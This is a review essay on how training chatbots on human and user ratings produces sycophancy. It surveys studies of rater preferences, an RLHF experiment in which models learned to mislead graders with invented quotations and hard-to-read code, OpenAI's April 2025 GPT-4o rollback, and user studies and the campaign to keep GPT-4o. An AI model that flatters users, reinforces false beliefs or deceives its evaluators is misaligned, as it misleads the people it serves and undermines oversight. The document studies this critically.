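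## Training on real people's ratings, from misled graders to the GPT-4o update

Simulated users like flattery only if a researcher writes that into their prompts, but real raters need no such instruction. Developers have published large collections of real raters' choices between pairs of chatbot answers, which researchers can use to check how often people reward agreement and what a model learns from it.

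### What raters reward

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The chatbots gave more positive feedback on a poem or an argument when the user said they liked it or had written it. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

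Developers had trained all five on human feedback, so the researchers looked for a cause in a public Anthropic dataset, in which crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two answers. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which fitted the user's beliefs better. Then they fitted this formula to the crowdworkers' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

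Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if neither does. Each α measures how much the raters cared about that feature, and σ converts the total into a probability. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of choices the researchers had held back.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer won. The effect was small, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also helped an answer win.

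The two features conflict when the user is wrong. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and used the preference model behind Claude 2 to compare answers that endorsed them with answers that corrected them. The model scored the endorsement above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time.

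Crowdworkers also preferred the explained corrections overall, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They didn't hold the misconceptions themselves and couldn't look anything up, so they made mistakes because they couldn't always tell which answer was true, not because they enjoyed being agreed with. The test was also hard, because each endorsement of a misconception was the most convincing of 4,096 attempts.

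Training on such preferences had mixed effects. When the researchers used Claude 2's preference model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured decreased, but two kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Sycophancy was already present before reinforcement learning began, so human ratings can't be its only source.

### Whose ratings, and about what

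A preference for agreeable answers is harmless if the user is usually right, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, counted agreement as sycophantic only where the user's claim called for correction. They used a language model to judge whether each claim was valid and to rate each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The model's judgements matched people's on about 92% of the examples that people also labelled.

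They applied it to three public datasets, including the one Sharma and colleagues used. For moral or interpersonal claims that the grader considered invalid, the gap in the last column is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap for invalid moral claims |
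|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple account that human raters teach models to flatter. The overall gaps are modest, and they are often largest where agreement is appropriate. But the account fits Chatbot Arena better, because people there vote on answers to their own questions. Someone who asks about a quarrel in which she was wrong seems fairly likely to vote for the answer that takes her side.

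The datasets differ in their questions and models as well as their raters, so the comparison can't show that judging one's own conversation causes the larger gap. The comparison is still a reason not to assume that findings about paid annotators apply to users who click thumbs up or thumbs down.

### Graders with three minutes

Until 2024, most experiments on misleading models had deliberately built in the misbehaviour. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether it also arises from ordinary training, and recruited people to judge the results.

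In the reading task, a model chose one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 graders, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases. For 250 questions in each task, the graders judged outputs from a model before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had written them.

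Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from Chatbot Arena votes (the "general" reward), and the other from people's judgements of arguments in this kind of task. For programming, the researchers used an automatic reward that imitated human graders. Graders in a pilot had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

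| Task | Change in approval | Graders' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. With the task-specific reward, graders ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on a question with two options, where random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time.

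After training, the reading model argued for wrong answers more consistently and invented more believable quotations and statistics. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the graders' tests. In one example, its incorrect program passed every test the graders had written but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's incorrect program passed 58.3%, but its code was easy to read and the error easy to find.

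The graders used the full three minutes on the reading questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones (558 seconds versus 540), so they weren't being lazy.

The models' outputs became harder to judge, though Wen and colleagues' description of the result, that RLHF weakens people's ability to evaluate, could suggest that the graders got worse. The models had learned to give people false beliefs without changing what they valued. The researchers paid graders more for correct verdicts, and a grader who saw the answer key would presumably have withdrawn her approval. The researchers did not feed the graders' verdicts back into the training, so the experiment covers only half of the feedback loop.

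### A model that couldn't have known the answer

The study has a serious flaw. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*) had planned to build on its code. (Micah Carroll also worked on the simulated-user experiments.) They noticed that their retrained reading models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time, and found the cause.

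The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or word fragments, but the code cut them off after 482 during training. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were never given the passage. The model being trained usually couldn't produce the right answer except by guessing, and the reward model couldn't have identified it, so the only way to raise the score was to make answers sound convincing.

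Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems for the general-reward version of the reading task and switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, that could take in whole passages. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. In the original study, accuracy in this version had stayed around 50%, the level expected from guessing.

They also ran the newer model with the old truncation. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore doesn't fully explain the original decline, though restoring it raised the newer model's accuracy from near chance to 72%.

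The programming task had a milder version of the problem. The code cut off about a third of the prompts and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that graders found hard to read.

The critique's three researchers reran only one of the original paper's three set-ups and didn't repeat its human study. When they contacted the original's first author, he replied that human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the story in full either. The researchers object that those judges had other aids, and that the published paper doesn't mention the restriction.

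Whatever caused the models' behaviour, the graders did make mistakes. People with the full passage in front of them approved 70% of the wrong answers from one of the trained models. This shows that a model can learn to give convincing answers when it can't give correct ones, which could happen again whenever a question is too hard for the model to answer and the reward can't reliably score the answer. It doesn't show that a normal training run has the same effect when the model is able to answer correctly.

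Chandna and colleagues also distinguish between annotator feedback and user feedback. They doubt that the study shows much about annotator feedback, but accept that training on user feedback has already led a deployed system to mislead people.

### Five days in April 2025

The best-documented case of training on users' ratings is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI began releasing it on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. By Sunday the company had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it started restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

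In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short post from the same week, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its longer post of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI trains such updates by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals that measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also included changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

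Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9, and training maximises

primary score + w × approval score

The flattering reply wins only if w is above 0.5. Suppose two teams each propose a change that adds 0.3 to w. With either change alone, the honest reply wins by 0.95 to 0.87. With both, w is 0.6 and the flattering reply wins by 1.14 to 1.10. Each team could test its own change and find nothing wrong. OpenAI similarly reported that each change in the GPT-4o update had looked beneficial by itself.

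OpenAI tested the combined model, and its standard evaluations generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mainly worried about tone and style, and OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process. It released the model on the strength of the evaluations and the A/B test, despite the testers' unease.

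### Choosing the version that people came back to

For the *New York Times* investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke anonymously. They report that engineers made many versions of the GPT-4o update and kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. One of these, known internally as HH, stood out in A/B testing. Four unnamed employees said users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily.

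If that is right, user approval could have influenced the update twice, once as a reward during training and again when OpenAI chose between finished versions. A flattering version might have been chosen even if the thumbs signal had little effect during training. This is the outer loop that Krueger and colleagues warned about in their experiments on population-based training, here with company staff selecting versions using a measure that reflects what users do the next day. But there was only one round with a few candidates, and people may have come back because they liked HH from the start rather than because it had changed them.

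HH reportedly did well on daily returns, which also complicates OpenAI's explanation that it relied too much on short-term feedback. The company's first post promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but measuring that by whether people come back wouldn't necessarily have exposed the problem.

Many users complained about HH within hours, even though the testers had liked it. The people who complain online may not be typical users. Or people may enjoy flattery in one reply but tire of it when every reply has it, which a rating of a single answer can't capture. Neither OpenAI post has data that would distinguish between these explanations.

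Users probably complained about GPT-4o quickly because it flattered so many of them. In the simulated-user experiments, training produced a chatbot that misbehaved only with the few users who rewarded it. If GPT-4o had flattered only the few users who rewarded flattery, most people would have had nothing to complain about.

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI went back to a version from late March called GG. OpenAI describes the restored version as more balanced. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and the *Times* reports that these included GG. If so, GPT-4o was already too agreeable before OpenAI added the rating signal in April, so that signal can't fully explain the model's sycophancy.

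### Millions of comparisons a day

One possible source of the earlier sycophancy is a different kind of user feedback. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two replies and asks which is better. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported on this in the *Wall Street Journal* article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, which Low (2025) reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. According to the article, ChatGPT asked for these comparisons millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on a distillation of the choices. Staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization".

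Almost all of this rests on unnamed people who worked on the model. They also told Schechner and colleagues that:

- early versions trained heavily on user signals showed little improvement in science or reasoning
- an anonymous version did far better than expected on LM Arena, the public site formerly called Chatbot Arena
- some staff had warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe
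- the method raised the number of daily users by what one person called a "wow" bump

People have good reason to prefer a clearer or friendlier reply, even when its science is no better. So more approval without much more competence isn't evidence that the model misled anyone, though it looks like the pattern that Wen and colleagues found.

In its two posts, OpenAI mentions side-by-side comparisons only for testing models, not for training them. The accounts are compatible, since in the May post OpenAI calls the thumbs signal "additional" and doesn't list the signals it already used. If both are accurate, the April update added thumbs ratings to the training of a model that users' choices had already shaped for about a year.

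### What OpenAI could have tested

In its May post, OpenAI gives an "early assessment" that the changes "may have" contributed together, and says that user feedback was "likely" amplifying the shift. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite. They report that OpenAI's teams examined HH and found that the cause was training that gave too much weight to exchanges users liked. Their article doesn't describe how the teams established this.

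OpenAI's account is good evidence about the company's decisions. OpenAI had good reason not to admit that it had overruled its own testers, so the admission is believable. The account also establishes that user ratings were part of the reward and that a more sycophantic model did well with the users who tried it.

The ratings could plausibly have caused the sycophancy, but no public test has confirmed it. The update changed at least three things at once, and neither post gives a sycophancy score for the version before or after. The standard check is an *ablation*, which means removing one component and training again. The rating signal, the memory changes and the fresher data could each be present or absent, which gives eight combinations to train. If sycophancy rose in all four that included the ratings and in none of the others, the ratings would be the cause. If it rose only when all three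 changes were present, OpenAI's phrase "tipping the scales" would be a good description. Training all eight would be expensive, and only OpenAI could do it.

Even a clean result would show only that the model had learned what users already liked. The full release lasted a few days, and neither post reports tracking whether individual users' tastes or opinions changed. The posts also contain no evidence that the model planned to win people over.

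### User feedback after the rollback

OpenAI promised in May 2025 to treat behaviour problems, such as deception and personality, as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some models early. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

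GPT-5, released that August, was less agreeable, and some users disliked its colder tone so much that Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. When OpenAI later set 13 February 2026 as GPT-4o's retirement date, it said 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used the model every day, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune*.

The commercial pressure continued. According to four employees whom the *Times* doesn't name, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff in October 2025 that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and linked to a memo with the goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. In a December memo that Schechner and colleagues quote, Altman asked for "better use of user signals" and said OpenAI should come top on LM Arena.

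OpenAI told the *Journal* that it had adjusted its training so that user feedback would not become too powerful. A spokeswoman said the company balances feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing. Neither statement specifies how much weight each gets, and OpenAI thought the weighting was what had gone wrong in April. *CharacterFlywheel*, by contrast, reports a decision not to train directly on predicted thumbs-up ratings.

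Developers can replace some human ratings with those of a language model that scores answers against written criteria, but these ratings can also reward sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an automated judge favour sycophantic answers. They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with criteria that either emphasised or suppressed each value. After 1,000 steps, emphasising the values produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than suppressing them. Values chosen at random increased such agreement in some cases and reduced it in others, so the result shows a possible effect of badly chosen criteria rather than a typical one.

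To measure sycophancy in finished models, the same team built SycoDrift, a set of 3,298 messages designed to draw out agreement. Each message is labeled for whether the user's claim is valid, how much is at stake and whether the user seems open to disagreement. A model gets credit for agreeing with a user who is right, whereas simply counting agreement would penalize it.

Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. An earlier conversation with a different persona also raised it, while a long analytical text lowered it slightly. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence of a broad increase. The SycoDrift result is evidence of a broad increase in a test with synthetic users, and the effect appears without further training. A developer that stopped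 using thumbs ratings would still have to check how its chatbot's memory of users affects its answers.

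## What agreeable chatbots do to their users' judgement and ratings

Researchers have tested whether a flattering chatbot changes its users, which OpenAI's earlier posts about GPT-4o don't cover. They randomly assigned people to more or less agreeable chatbots, then measured participants' judgement and their opinion of the chatbot.

An agreeable chatbot could affect both its users' judgement and their ratings without creating a feedback loop. Suppose a chatbot takes a man's side in a quarrel with his sister, and he comes away surer that he was right and gives the chatbot a high rating. If he rated it highly only because agreement is pleasant, his new certainty did not affect the rating. There is a feedback loop if the change in users' judgement leads them to rate the chatbot higher, choose it more often or defend it.

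### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

On the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, people describe a dispute and readers vote on who behaved badly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 language models 2,000 posts in which readers had sided against the writer. On average, the models affirmed the writer's actions in 51% of cases.

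They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In two, people imagined being at fault in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an agreeable or a disapproving chatbot. The table shows how much higher or lower the agreeable groups scored on 7-point scales.

| | Imagined dispute, varying the reply's tone (804 people) | Imagined dispute, varying its supposed author (801) | Real conflict, live chat (800) |
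|---|---|---|---|
| Felt in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likely to come back for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

A warm tone made no significant difference to how people judged the dispute. Telling them that a person had written the reply made no significant difference either, though they rated the reply higher if they believed a person had written it. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of people who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement.

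The effects were smallest in the live chat, the most realistic of the three experiments. All three lack a neutral comparison. If a neutral reply would have left people almost as sure of themselves as an agreeable one, most of the gap would come from criticism making people humbler, not from agreement making them more stubborn. Cheng and colleagues left out "neutral" replies partly because they found that people often read them as mild approval.

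The agreeable chatbot changed people's judgement and got better ratings, but people rated it in the same session, so the experiments can't show whether the change in judgement contributed to the ratings. Researchers could test this by having both groups rate the same new replies a week later. If the people who had talked to the agreeable chatbot scored agreeable replies higher than the other group did, the chatbot would have changed how they evaluate replies.

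### Three weeks of advice

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), which Cheng and Lee also worked on, reports five studies that did include a neutral chatbot. The researchers recorded 12,766 conversations with 3,075 people. Every chatbot ran on the same version of GPT-4o. One had instructions to support the user's views, while a second step removed validating language from each of the neutral chatbot's replies.

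In the first two studies, people wanted understanding and validation more from friends and family than from an AI, but they felt that the sycophantic chatbot gave them more of both than the neutral one did. They rated the two chatbots' practical advice about equally. In the third study, 592 people discussed a personal problem with one of the two chatbots and then predicted how a conversation about it with someone close to them would go. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected to have to work harder to be understood (by 0.18 standard deviations) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (by 0.26).

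The fourth study followed 1,364 people for three weeks. The researchers assigned them a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or no chatbot. People with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as whether to end a friendship. The researchers chose topics where the user might be about to do something unwise, so that agreement could do harm.

People in all groups still preferred to take personal problems to friends and family. But the preference was 0.37 points weaker on a 7-point scale (0.19 standard deviations) among people who used the sycophantic chatbot than among those who used the neutral one. Users of the sycophantic chatbot were also less satisfied with their real-life social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although they spent about as much time with others.

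These effects are small, and the sycophantic and neutral groups did not differ significantly on three of the study's four main outcomes: how well understood people felt by others, how humble they were about their own opinions, and how likely they were to think themselves better than average. The finding about social satisfaction came from a measure the researchers had listed in advance as exploratory. In an additional study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot didn't make people blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral chatbot did. This makes it more likely that criticism caused part of the gap in the earlier experiments, though the studies did not measure identical outcomes.

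The three-week study also comes closest to testing whether a chatbot changes how people rate it. After each session, people rated how well the chatbot had understood them. These ratings rose over the three weeks with both the neutral and the sycophantic chatbot, but faster with the sycophantic one. The chatbots kept no memory of earlier sessions, so the ratings can't have risen because the chatbots learned about their users over time. Most likely the people had changed, perhaps by growing attached or by learning to explain themselves better.

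But feeling understood was the only session rating that rose with use. People consistently rated the sycophantic chatbot more helpful than the neutral one, but that rating didn't increase. A company might therefore have gained from the change in its users if it trained its model on whether they felt understood, but not if it trained on whether they found the answers helpful.

In the fifth study, 500 new people had short conversations with sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, without knowing which was which. Asked which one they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best, not that its advice was the most useful. They chose after three exchanges with each chatbot, so the result shows what people like at first. Offering the same choice to people who had just finished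 the three-week study would have tested whether using a sycophantic chatbot makes people more likely to choose one.

### Growing surer of the wrong rule

A chatbot can also mislead people by choosing which true examples to show them, even without flattery or false statements. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested this on 557 people with a version of a classic puzzle. They told participants that a hidden rule had produced the numbers 2, 4, 6. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and got another sequence from a chatbot running GPT-5.1.

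The rule was that all three numbers are even. Someone who guesses "even numbers going up by two" and then sees 8, 10, 12 will feel more confident, although the new sequence fits both rules. Seeing 2, 8, 14 would show them that the guess was wrong.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even-number sequences | 29.5% | −56.8 |
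| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The chatbot without special instructions had about the same effect as one instructed to confirm every guess. A fifth version had instructions to praise users' thinking enthusiastically but none about which sequences to show, and 11.8% of its users found the rule. The choice of examples therefore seems to have mattered more than the praise.

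About 16% of people in the random-sequence group dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. But even if none of the dropouts had found the rule, the success rate with random sequences would have been about four times the rate with the ordinary chatbot.

Batista and Griffiths also show mathematically why such conversations go nowhere. Let h be a possible rule, d₀ what the user has seen so far and d₁ the chatbot's next example. Suppose she names a rule with a probability equal to her belief in it, the chatbot picks an example to fit that rule, and she treats the example as independent evidence. Then

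E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

The left side is her belief in h after the new example, averaged over all the ways the conversation could go, and the right side is her belief beforehand. If 1,000 such users each start 60% sure of a rule, their average belief will still be 60% after the conversation. But each user tends to become surer of one rule or another, so the group becomes more confident without becoming better informed.

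The study didn't include people's ratings of the chatbots. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller experiment in which 24 students debugged machine-learning code with two chatbots, one that went along with their misconceptions and one that corrected them. The students did significantly worse with the agreeable chatbot, but they rated the two as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% noticed no difference. The experiment was so small that it could easily have missed a moderate difference in ratings. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that misleading people always leads to better ratings.

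### How a rational person can spiral

By late 2025, the Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases of people becoming dangerously confident in outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) asked whether this could happen even to an ideal Bayesian reasoner, who holds each belief with some probability and updates that probability by exactly as much as the evidence warrants.

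In their model, a user is unsure whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion. If she thinks there is a 70% chance that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two news items. If vaccines are safe, each item has a 60% chance of pointing to "safe" and a 40% chance of pointing to "dangerous". If vaccines are dangerous, the chances are reversed.
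3. The chatbot reports one item. With probability π it is sycophantic and reports whatever best supports the user's stated opinion, inventing it if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two items at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user updates her belief, and the next round begins.

In the simulations, vaccines are safe. The user starts at 50–50 and at first assumes that the chatbot is always impartial. Each "dangerous" item then multiplies the odds that vaccines are dangerous by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each "safe" item divides them by 1.5. Chandra and colleagues count it as a catastrophic spiral if she becomes 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous within 100 rounds. That takes odds of 99 to 1, so she has to hear 12 more "dangerous" items than "safe" ones (1.5¹² is about 130). An impartial chatbot reports "safe" items 60% of the time, so the chance of a spiral is below 1%.

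Now suppose π is 1. The user is equally likely to voice either opinion first. If she says "dangerous", the chatbot agrees and she becomes 60% sure. She is then more likely to say "dangerous" again, and if she does, the chatbot's support makes her 69% sure. Half of these users end up convinced that vaccines are dangerous, and the other half end up right by luck. The chatbot supports whichever opinion the user gave last and doesn't favour either view.

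Preventing the chatbot from inventing evidence helps but doesn't solve the problem. If it has two true items to choose from, each with a 40% chance of pointing to "dangerous", it can find at least one that does 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). A user who keeps voicing that fear will therefore hear more true items that support it than contradict it.

Another remedy is to warn the user. Chandra and colleagues modelled a user who knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies but not how often it is sycophantic (π). She starts by treating every value of π as equally likely, then updates both her estimate of π and her belief about vaccines after each reply. If the chatbot nearly always supports what she has just said, she soon works out that it is sycophantic and stops learning from it. Spirals become much rarer, and above a π of about 0.6 they become rarer still as π rises, because the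 sycophancy is more obvious.

Spirals can still happen after the warning because she can't be sure whether the chatbot is agreeing to flatter her or because she is right. If it is sycophantic 30% of the time, most of its replies are honest, and ignoring them all would throw away good evidence. She therefore has to give each reply some weight, and an unlucky run of agreement can still lead her to the wrong conclusion.

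A sycophant that tells only the truth is even harder to detect. When the user says vaccines are dangerous, such a chatbot supports her 64% of the time. An honest chatbot would support her 60% of the time if vaccines really were dangerous, so the two are almost impossible to tell apart. A chatbot that invents evidence would support her every time. In the simulations, the truthful sycophant caused more spirals among warned users than the chatbot that invented evidence.

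However, the risk to a warned user is small. If her picture of the chatbot is correct, probability theory limits her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the falsehood to about 1%, averaged over the values of π she considers possible. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a slight increase in risk would affect many people if a billion use chatbots.

They also describe their ideal user as an upper limit on how well real people could resist. This may be too pessimistic, because their user hears only from the chatbot. A real person can ask a doctor, and one frank conversation may undo a lot of selective evidence. But two men whose cases the researchers cite came to suspect that their chatbots were sycophantic, and their delusions still grew.

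The model fixes the chatbot's behaviour in advance, and the user never rates anything. It therefore explains how agreement could change a person's beliefs, but not how a chatbot might learn to do this from her feedback.

### What Claude's users approved of

Real conversations come with real ratings, though nobody assigned the chatbot's behaviour at random. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Anthropic's own models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with its chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could "disempower" the user in one of three ways:

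- **Reality distortion** leads the user to false beliefs, for example when the chatbot confirms that government agents are following him.
- **Value judgement distortion** puts the chatbot's moral verdicts in place of the user's own, such as whether her partner is a bad person.
- **Action distortion** means that the chatbot takes over personal decisions or writes personal messages, which may not reflect what the user values.

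Each label describes a *potential* for harm, because what happened afterwards is rarely clear from one conversation. Reality distortion was the most common of the three at the severe level, with severe potential for it in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1% of those about software.

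Some transcripts contained signs that the harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. In 0.018%, users had typically sent a message Claude had drafted and then regretted it.

The researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation. The share was also above average when users had adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted on Claude's script or its moral verdict against their own values.

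The low ratings in that last group result partly from the method. The classifier identified these cases largely by expressions of regret, and people who have just said they regret taking the chatbot's advice are unlikely to press thumbs up. The group wouldn't have included anyone who sent a scripted message and was pleased with the result, or who regretted it but never told Claude.

This data comes closest to showing a closed loop among users who had adopted false beliefs, since they seem to have changed and they rated their conversations well. But many of them were already building up the belief and looking for someone to confirm it, so they might have given equally high ratings without becoming any surer. The ratings also apply to whole conversations, and Sharma and colleagues have no record of how the same people would have rated a chatbot that disagreed.

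Training on these ratings could therefore reward distortion, much as it did with the gameable users in simulations. But companies usually train on more than raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 test prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, then picked the best of up to 32 answers using one of Anthropic's preference models, which was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. This did not change the rate of disempowering answers much.

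The classifier is also somewhat imprecise. More than 95% of its labels were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but by that standard it could label a case moderate when the human chose severe and still count as agreeing.

### A rising trend among people who leave feedback

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment grew between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Signs of actual harm also increased in the summer of 2025, then declined towards the end of the year.

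The rise looks like what a closed loop would produce, with training on each round of ratings making the model distort a little more, but Sharma and colleagues say they can't attribute it to any single cause. It roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, though it was spread over several months. People also had more conversations about risky subjects such as relationships, but the rate rose within those subjects too.

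Their main caution is about who submits feedback. Suppose 100 people each rate a conversation in one month. Forty of them are complaining about broken code, and three of the other conversations, or 3% of the total, are potentially disempowering. If a better model then reduces the complaints about code to ten, the same three conversations are 3 out of 70, or 4.3%. The share could also rise because people have become more willing to confide in a chatbot, or because a more vulnerable group has started leaving ratings. The analysis treats each conversation separately, so it can't follow individual users to distinguish between these explanations.

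### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Within hours, thousands of people were protesting, many under the hashtag #keep4o. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." The protesters asked OpenAI to bring GPT-4o back, keep it permanently, and let paying customers choose their model.

OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers within days, but later scheduled it to be retired from ChatGPT in February 2026. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), the company also announced that developers' access would end that month. The campaign continued. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) reports that about 11% of the more than 57,000 posts it analysed were about collective action.

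One researcher quoted in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* saw a safety problem in this, because a model tuned for emotional rapport can lead its users to oppose its removal. If that happened here, it would be an example of people defending a system that had changed them. The paper suggests reading the protest as grief over a lost attachment, not as a rational judgement that the new model was less capable.

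The posts themselves are more mixed. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyses 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed an emotional bond with GPT-4o, and some of these described it as a friend who had died. About 13% described depending on it for work, and 6% expressed both. Some users complained that GPT-5 was less creative or less reliable. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes similar complaints about GPT-5's reasoning, alongside expressions of loss, in Japanese and English.

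Losing the choice seems to have been a separate grievance. Posts that mentioned it were nearly twice as likely to make demands about users' rights (27.7% against 14.9%), but not significantly more likely to express grief. Lai treats this as an association. The highest rate, 51.6%, was among posts with words such as "forced", but there were only 31 of them.

The campaign has at least three possible explanations. GPT-4o may have changed people by making them attached to it or dependent on its approval. It may have attracted people who already wanted a warm, agreeable companion, while everyone else moved on without complaint. Or it may have been better at what the protesters used it for, in which case protesting its removal was reasonable.

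The 1,482 posts are a self-selected sample. They came from only 381 accounts, and people who were happy with GPT-5 had no reason to use the hashtag. The 0.1% of ChatGPT users who still used GPT-4o every day before its retirement look like a small, devoted group, but that figure understates demand because only subscribers could still choose the model.

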